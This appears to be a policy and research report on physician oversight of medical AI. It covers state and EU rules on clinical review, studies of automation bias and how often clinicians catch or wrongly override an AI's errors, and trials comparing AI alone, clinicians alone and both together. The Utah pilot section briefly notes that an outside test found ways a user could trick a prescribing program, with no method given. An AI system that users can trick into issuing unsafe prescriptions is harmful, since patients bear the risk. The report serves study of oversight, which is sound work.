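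The results also don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the doctors caught. When a doctor agrees with the AI, the AI may be right, or both may have missed the same thing. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information its program had collected, so they could easily fail to notice that something relevant was missing. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, similarly wrote in a letter about the pilot that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

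Other evidence from the pilot is mildly reassuring. About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between doctors and the AI as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. But an outside test found ways a determined user might trick the program. The state has since removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation, according to the same slides.

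In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This addressed the immediate concern, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can do without the physician's review. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

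### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment because the device rules nearly always place software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class.

Article 14 covers human oversight and is addressed mainly to the maker. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The maker can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be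 able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

Legislation rarely mentions automation bias by name, and the American state laws above do not mention it in their provisions on clinical review. Article 14 does, but it only requires the maker to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. The maker does not have to show that radiologists using its product resist wrong answers. A maker might comply with a warning in the manual and a short training module, but a radiologist who knows about automation bias may still be subject to it.

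Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing an AI medical device be able to step in, but it does not require anyone to review each diagnosis. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A hospital could in principle run an autonomous eye test under Article 14 if a suitable person was monitoring it and could stop it.

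Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the organizations that use the system, such as hospitals. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Requiring authority excludes anyone who has no power to change the result. Article 26 does not define competence or require the overseer to be a doctor. Deployers must also monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital could use those logs to count how often its staff override the AI, although the article does not require this.

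Hospitals do not have to comply with any of this yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date to August 2, 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and came into force three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the duties apply earlier, from December 2, 2027. This could matter for emergency triage software, which the Act also lists among these systems.

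The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary technical standards are ready in time, and those standards could make the oversight duties more specific. But the amendment also lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own laws already contain similar rules on AI, and CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* includes medical devices among the areas concerned. The duties that apply in 2028 may therefore be narrower than those in the 2024 text.

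### How the laws compare

The table compares the laws on who reviews the AI's output, what the reviewer must see, when the review happens, whether the reviewer can override the AI, and whether anyone checks that the review works. The Utah entry covers only the first 250 patients.

| Law | Who reviews | What they must see | When | Power to override | Check on the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
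| Texas SB 1188 | The practitioner using the AI | Records created with AI | Not specified | Not mentioned | None specified |
| California AB 3030 | A licensed or certified provider, if the clinic wants to omit the disclaimer | The message to the patient | Before sending, by implication | Not mentioned | None specified |
| California AB 1979 | No one has to, but a licensed professional must be able to use her own judgment | Not specified | Whenever the output informs care | Implied | None specified |
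| Utah agreement | A licensed physician | The renewal decision and the patient's history | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | Yes | Monthly reports of agreement with the AI |
| EU AI Act | A competent person chosen by the hospital | Enough to interpret the output | While the system is in use | Yes, explicitly | The hospital monitors the system, not the reviewer |

The EU's AI Act gives the reviewer the clearest power to reject the AI's answer, but it does not require a review of every case. Texas requires a practitioner to review every AI-created record, but does not specify how to test the diagnosis in it. Of these arrangements, only the first phase of Utah's agreement clearly requires a doctor to examine each decision before it affects the patient, and that requirement is meant to be temporary.

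None of these laws sets a performance standard for the reviewer, such as a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch, a limit on how many correct answers the reviewer may wrongly change, or a minimum time per case. Utah comes closest because it collects figures on agreement, but it uses them to judge the AI. A doctor in Texas who read every AI-generated record and missed every error might still satisfy the review condition, as long as the records met the Medical Board's standards.

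A regulator could test reviewers directly by mixing cases with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they correct, with safeguards to keep the test cases from affecting real patients. The test would also need cases the AI had got right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

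## How often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Researchers have measured how many of an AI's mistakes clinicians catch, mostly by giving them AI answers that the researchers knew were wrong. In these experiments, clinicians usually corrected between 20% and about 60% of the wrong answers. The figure depends on their experience, the kind of mistake and whether they could have made the diagnosis without the AI.

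### What a study needs to measure

The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. To measure it, researchers need a set of outputs that they know are wrong. They can't use the rate at which doctors agree with the AI instead, because it can be similar for a doctor who catches every error and one who catches none. If an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, a doctor who corrects only the five errors agrees with it 95 times, and a doctor who approves everything agrees 100 times.

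A small study of an accurate AI includes too few mistakes to measure reliably how often reviewers catch them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) showed 13 ear, nose and throat doctors 100 photographs of eardrums along with a program's diagnoses. The program got the main diagnosis wrong on five photographs, which gave the doctors 65 chances in total to catch an error. Each of the five accounted for a fifth of those chances, so one very difficult photograph could have lowered the catch rate by 20 percentage points.

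Most researchers therefore plant errors, either by altering a real program's answers or by inventing a program. They then have to make sure that the cases with planted errors aren't harder than the others. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of primary care physicians and medical students, the invented AI was right about 18 pictures and wrong about three. Participants did worse on those three pictures even before they saw the AI's advice, and the gap widened afterwards. Only the widening can be attributed to the AI.

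### Automation bias and sensible reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. The idea comes from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

A low catch rate does not prove automation bias. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own and her AI tool is right 95% of the time. If she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, she does best to follow them all, because she will make 5 mistakes in 100 cases instead of 20. Her catch rate is then zero, even though her reliance on the tool is sensible. It would be automation bias if the scan showed that the tool was wrong and she would have noticed this without its advice. The best evidence of automation bias therefore comes from studies in which the same clinicians read the same cases with and without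 the AI.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a language model gave a biased answer about a rare blood disease, physicians' second attempts at a diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, even though the physicians tended to rate such answers as neutral or bad. Some may have deferred to the model. Others may never have known the right diagnosis, so a wrong answer didn't help them.

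Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. In Yi and colleagues' experiment, the doctors' final diagnoses were wrong in about 129 of 1,300 assessments. The program was wrong in only 65, so in at least 64 assessments the doctor was wrong when the program was right. The doctors' wrong-override rate, the share of the program's right answers that they replaced with wrong ones, was therefore somewhere between 5% and 10%. When the program contradicted the diagnosis they had made three months earlier, professors adopted its answer 66% of the time and senior residents 84%. With the program's help, the professors ended up less accurate than the senior residents (89.7% against 93.8%), although they had started out well ahead.

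Wrong overrides were more common in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. If that is a share of all 1,034 decisions, the wrong-override rate was about 19% and the catch rate about 36%. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis after the AI had agreed with it.

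Radiologists seem to show the same reluctance in routine care. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of 54,991 women, AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists, and the radiologists then discussed the flagged cases and decided which women to recall for more tests. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI. Of the women recalled, 3.4% in the first group and 22% in the second had breast cancer. The radiologists evidently wanted stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the AI. They may still have recalled the right women from the AI-only group, and the investigators planned to count the missed cancers later.

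### Two experiments from 2023

In the best-known experiment on wrong AI advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

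When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time, and their wrong-override rates were 18% to 20%. When the suggestion was wrong, the catch rate, or the share of cases given the right rating, was 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy except when the AI was wrong. A hospital that checked only how well its radiologists did with correct suggestions could not have told the best reviewers from the worst. Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion for every image, so the results don't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

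*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared diagnoses made with and without AI by 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Half of the participants also got image-based explanations showing which features the model had relied on.

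| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured against clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. In the group without explanations, a biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raised it. At those rates, the software would reduce clinicians' overall accuracy if more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased.

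The explanations should have exposed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that the biased models were looking at irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Accuracy was only 2.3 points higher with them than without, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA's exemption for decision support software depends on clinicians being able to use this kind of information. (That software may not analyze images, so written reasons might work better.)

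### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led it, according to its MedPath registration. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got a version in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

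Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. A separate score for the participant's first-choice diagnosis gave full credit for the best answer and half credit for a reasonable alternative. The averages on that score were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 18.3 points.

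These averages understate the effect of the flawed advice, because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% for first-choice diagnosis on the other three. That is the closest the results come to showing how often physicians caught the errors, and it is probably too high. Some of the points were half credit for a diagnosis that wasn't the best one. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some physicians may have scored well without ever seeing the wrong advice.

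The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so the 18-point gap combines the harm from the errors with the loss of help that the other physicians were getting. Because everyone had taken the course on AI, the trial can't show whether it was useful. The trial does show that knowing about automation bias isn't enough to prevent it. This matters for the EU's AI Act, which requires makers to enable overseers to remain aware of that bias.

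### Working out a catch rate

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports the counts needed to calculate both rates. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected each recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were wrong.

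The 68 participants each saw 11 wrong recommendations and 10 correct ones from the AI. They rejected 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 50%. They also rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones, a wrong-override rate of 16.5%.

Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and 50 answers were missing. Choudhury and colleagues counted these as rejections. Without them, the catch rate is 350 ÷ 724, or 48%, and the wrong-override rate is 86 ÷ 654, or 13%. More importantly, participants didn't have to offer a diagnosis. Some who rejected a wrong recommendation might have replaced it with another wrong one, so 50% is an upper limit on the share of errors they would have corrected.

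After each case, the participants learned whether the AI had been right, and they won or lost points accordingly. This feedback doesn't seem to have made them better at spotting errors. The AI's first wrong recommendation came in the fifth case, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations, although by then they knew that the AI made mistakes. The later cases may have been harder.

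Participants did trust wrong recommendations less than right ones, by an average of about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. Evidently a clinician can doubt a recommendation and still accept it.

Most of the participants were nurses, whose work may not include making a diagnosis, so the 50% catch rate is not a reliable estimate for doctors. The participants also came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their credentials.

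### False findings and missed ones

A reviewer makes an error of commission when she accepts a false finding from the AI, and an error of omission when she misses a disease that the AI also missed. In screening, errors of omission are usually worse for the patient, because a false alarm leads to another test that can correct it, but a missed cancer does not.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers responded to real mistakes by a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with the AI's marks on the images. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer and another 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

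For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers alone but five or six with AI, even though the readers saw every image, whether or not the AI had marked it.

False alarms had the opposite effect, raising the readers' specificity from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. The AI put three marks on one normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

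Both results could also be explained by readers recalling fewer women in the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms whatever the AI had marked. Everyone read without AI first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading. Eye-tracking slightly supports the idea that readers relied on the AI, since they fixed their gaze a little less often on cases with a missed cancer (0.44 times per second, down from 0.47), but that seems a small change to account for so many missed cancers.

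The researchers concluded that software makers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. But software usually catches more cancers by placing more marks on images. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on images with no marks and 34 seconds on images with four or more.

False findings can also harm patients, especially when they lead straight to treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings that had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of all cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

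### Who resists wrong advice

Experience helps radiologists catch the AI's mistakes in mammograms, but even experienced ones miss some. For *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered ones in 65 of 180 readings (36%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When they rated the mammogram first, they switched from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one almost as often (34%). The least experienced pair followed 41.7% of the altered ratings that came first and the most experienced pair 30.0%, a difference of seven readings out of 60 per pair.

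The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that reported the effects of right and wrong AI advice separately. Wrong advice often made clinicians less accurate, though experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students. Right feedback raised it by about 13 points both overall and among students.

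In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), 223 physicians and nurses judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound was damaged by moisture. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the AI's recommendation was correct. For a clinician with a 50% chance of being right, a tenfold increase in the odds would raise that chance to 91%. Long experience and good performance without AI were associated with more correct decisions, but general trust in AI made no significant difference. The overall effect of adding the AI was unclear because wrong recommendations did about as much harm as right ones did good.

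Clinicians did best in a dermatology study in Nature Medicine, which tested primary care clinicians and members of the public on pictures of skin disease. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice misled the public, particularly when a language model explained it, but that clinicians resisted it. Orson Xu, the lead author, thinks this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the AI's explanation with their training, while laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion. That can't be the full explanation, since Dratsch's radiologists had training too. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even in this study, clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

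Dermatologists also resisted AI in an experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), where 223 participants classified pictures of skin lesions. According to Choudhury and colleagues' summary, they followed correct advice more than wrong advice, but relied far more on themselves than on the AI. Specialists who hardly rely on an AI will catch many of its mistakes but benefit little when it is right.

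We may know less about how well pathologists catch the AI's mistakes than about how well other specialists do. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* notes that most earlier studies of AI in pathology examined whether it made pathologists more accurate, but not whether they could still judge independently when its prediction was false.

Clinicians do not necessarily miss an AI's mistakes more often than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a colleague or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of disagreeing with any earlier opinion.

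### Objections to the experiments

The most serious objection to these experiments is that their AI was wrong far more often than any software a hospital would knowingly buy. The error rate was 30% in Dratsch's and Pesapane's experiments, 50% for the physicians who got flawed advice in Qazi's trial, and 52% in Choudhury's. Pesapane and colleagues accept the point, and present their results as evidence that wrong advice sways radiologists, not as an estimate of how often this happens in screening.

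Experiments with error-prone software exaggerate how many mistakes get past the reviewer. If software is wrong in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches half of its errors, five patients in 1,000 get a wrong diagnosis from it, compared with 150 if it is wrong in 30%. But the catch rate could well be lower with better software. A radiologist whose program has been right 200 times in a row has much less reason to check its next answer than one who has seen it fail several times in an hour, so the experiments may overstate the catch rate. Frequent errors should also make people doubt right answers, so the experiments probably overstate how often reviewers would reject right answers from reliable software. That rate was 5% to 10% with Yi and colleagues' program, which was right 95% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% in Dratsch's and Choudhury's experiments.

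The experiments also put no patient at risk, so participants might have taken less care than they would over a real mammogram. But they knew that researchers would grade them, and most had no other patients waiting, which may have made them more careful. In the study of heart tracings, which concerned treatment that patients received, clinicians rejected about three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses. That is better than in most of the experiments, but the errors they accepted had consequences.

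Participants were often new to the tools and had little time to learn where the tools go wrong. A radiologist who has used the same product for three years may know that it tends to miss a certain kind of tumor. In an editorial on Taib's study, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess called for research on how radiologists' behavior changes as they gain experience with AI, AuntMinnie reports. Familiarity might not raise the catch rate, though, because a doctor who has used a good program for years has mainly learned that it is nearly always right.

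Many of the samples are very small. Pesapane had six radiologists, Taib had ten readers and Qazi had 44 physicians, which is a good reason to distrust the exact figures and the comparisons between subgroups. The finding that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate is more reliable, because Jabbour and colleagues found the same thing with 457 clinicians.

### Why the results differ

The table lists catch rates and wrong-override rates from the studies that allow at least a rough calculation. A dash means the results give no usable figure.

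| Study | Reviewers and task | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists, mammograms | 20%, 25% and 46%, rising with experience | 18–20% |
| *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* | Endoscopists, Barrett's esophagus | About 36% | About 19% |
| Taib and colleagues | Screening readers, mammograms | 39% of missed cancers, 39% of false alarms | — |
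| Choudhury and colleagues | Mostly nurses, short written cases | At most 50% | 16% |
| Qazi's trial | Physicians, written cases | Roughly 62%, probably less | — |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Breast radiologists, mammograms | At most 64% | — |
| *Black Box Warning*, on heart tracings | Clinicians treating patients | About 75% | — |
| Yi and colleagues | Ear, nose and throat doctors, eardrum photographs | — | 5–10% |

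The figures differ partly because the researchers counted catches differently. Dratsch's radiologists had to give the right rating, while Choudhury's participants only had to reject the wrong one. Pesapane's figure is the share of altered ratings that radiologists did not follow, even if their own rating was also wrong. Choudhury's and Pesapane's figures would probably be lower under Dratsch's rule.

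Reviewers' own skill roughly limits how many of the AI's mistakes they can catch. Working alone, Taib's readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but with the AI they found only 39%. A better interface or more time might recover some of the 32% that they found alone but not with the AI. To find the 29% that they missed even when working alone, a hospital would need more skillful readers.

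How easily reviewers catch a mistake also depends on what kind it is. A rating that is off by one category is hard to recognize as wrong, because two competent radiologists might differ by that much. A false report of atrial fibrillation is easier to catch, because the doctor can check the tracing to see whether the heartbeat is regular. When the AI misses something, the reviewer has no specific claim to check and has to search the whole image as she would without the software.

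## Whether a clinician's check improves on the AI alone

A reviewer who catches half of an AI's mistakes can still add more errors than she removes, and the risk grows as the AI improves.

### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Call the AI's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate c and her wrong-override rate f. The AI gets a share e of the cases wrong, and the reviewer leaves 1 − c of those uncorrected. It gets the remaining 1 − e right, and she spoils a share f of them. The final error rate is the sum of the two:

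e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without the check, the error rate is e, so the check helps only if it removes more errors, e × c, than it adds, (1 − e) × f.

The formula assumes that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right diagnosis. This is always true when there are only two possible answers, such as referring a patient or not, because rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. With dozens of possible diagnoses, the assumption often fails. A doctor may correctly reject the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia but then wrongly diagnose heart failure. If a doctor rejects half of the AI's wrong answers but finds the right one in only half of those cases, the catch rate to use in the formula is 25%.

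Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, then out of 1,000 cases she corrects 80 of the 200 errors and wrongly overrides 40 of the 800 right answers. That leaves 160 errors, so her review lowers the error rate from 20% to 16%. If the hospital buys a better AI that is wrong in only 10% of cases, the same reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 errors and wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 right answers. That leaves 105 errors, so her review raises the error rate slightly, from 10% to 10.5%.

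A more accurate AI leaves a clinician of the same skill fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. She therefore has to be a better reviewer to correct as many errors as she introduces.

| AI's error rate | Catch rate needed if she spoils 5% of right answers | Share of right answers she can spoil if she catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 45% | 4.4% |
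| 5% | 95% | 2.1% |
| 2% | Impossible | 0.8% |

The check leaves accuracy unchanged when the AI's error rate equals f ÷ (c + f), which is about 11% for this reviewer. The rates from the experiments on wrong advice give much higher break-even points. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the break-even point is about 30% for the very experienced radiologists and about 50% for the inexperienced ones.

Growing trust may not solve the problem, though, because a doctor who trusts the AI more will spoil fewer right answers but also catch fewer errors. If both rates halve, the break-even point doesn't move. To move it, she has to get better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This may get harder as the AI improves, if the obvious errors disappear first.

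Errors also differ in how much harm they do, so a doctor's check can reduce total errors but increase total harm, or the reverse. The screening program from the start of this report missed 5 sick people out of 1,000 and wrongly flagged 95 healthy ones. Suppose a doctor reviews the flagged cases, clears 60 of the healthy people and mistakenly clears 4 of the sick. Total errors fall from 100 to 44, but missed patients rise from 5 to 9. If missing the disease does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm, her review increases total harm.

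A different doctor might read every case, find 3 of the 5 missed patients and raise 20 new false alarms. Her review would increase the number of errors from 100 to 117, but it would still be worthwhile if missing a patient is more than about seven times as bad as raising a false alarm.

### Early comparisons

Some of the first good evidence came from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023), radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The AI predictions did not, on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

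Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both were based on the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

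Goh and colleagues found something similar with a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, and also did better than the physicians who used it.

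These physicians could consult GPT-4 as they pleased, so they were not strictly reviewers. The result depended partly on what they typed into it, and Goh's team proposed lack of practice in writing prompts as one explanation.

The broadest of the early studies, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers far more than medicine. It pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when they were less accurate. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since a person who is less accurate than the AI usually has more chances to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

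Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them can have involved a modern language model.

### Trials of AI alone, clinicians alone and both

Members of Goh's team suspected that a better-designed program would help physicians more. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and point out where the two differed. Seventy American physicians, nearly all internists, worked on the same cases Goh used. Graders who did not know who had written each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

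Physicians using conventional resources averaged 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own averaged 85%, and those who saw it afterwards 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%. (The article's abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the median.)

The group that started from the AI's analysis is the closest to doctors double-checking an AI. These physicians did much better than they would have without the AI, but scored about two points below the AI alone. Since the AI's average came from only 30 answers, that gap could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore gives no sign that the physicians improved on the AI's answers, but it can't rule out a small improvement or a small decline.

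A 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues had a similar result for treatment decisions, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care and took longer than those without it, but they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

The most informative recent study, from dermatology, is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the one chosen by CORA, a program that looks up and cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 improved.

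Chanda and colleagues mention that the physicians did not exceed CORA's accuracy. Their published counts let us calculate why. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, an error rate of 12.5%. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those 92, a catch rate of 34%. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, they reached the wrong answer in 67, a wrong-override rate of 10%. Their review therefore removed 31 errors and added 67, raising the error rate to 17.4%. At those rates, CORA would have to be wrong about 24% of the time for their review to leave the error rate unchanged.

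In 61 of the 67 added errors, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not accept CORA's right one. In the other six, the physician and CORA had both been right, but the physician then switched to a wrong answer. Most of the added errors in this study therefore came from physicians sticking to their first opinion, as Agarwal and colleagues' finding about underweighted predictions would suggest.

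The physicians' first answer was right in 48 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong. If they had kept all 48 of those answers and accepted CORA's whenever it was right, they would have been right 94% of the time, compared with 87.5% for CORA alone. But they couldn't reliably tell when CORA was right and when it was wrong, and its citations sometimes misled them. They gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support.

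| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (median reasoning score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (average reasoning score) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues (right answers) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The AI had the highest score in all three studies. (The 92% for Goh's trial is a median from Everett and colleagues' article, so it doesn't exactly match the 16-point difference.) *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* reports almost no difference between AI alone (33.80 points) and physicians with AI (33.62), while physicians alone scored 28.97. But the study used only five cases, and the three groups scored nearly the same on diagnosis itself.

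Reviews of the wider literature are less one-sided. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that in studies with all three arms, clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone, and they called the evidence highly uncertain. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies by Liu and others, in which teams sometimes outperformed both the clinician and the AI, but less often than expected. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* argues that growing evidence shows collaboration can outperform either one alone, because software is good at recognizing patterns and clinicians are good at judging context.

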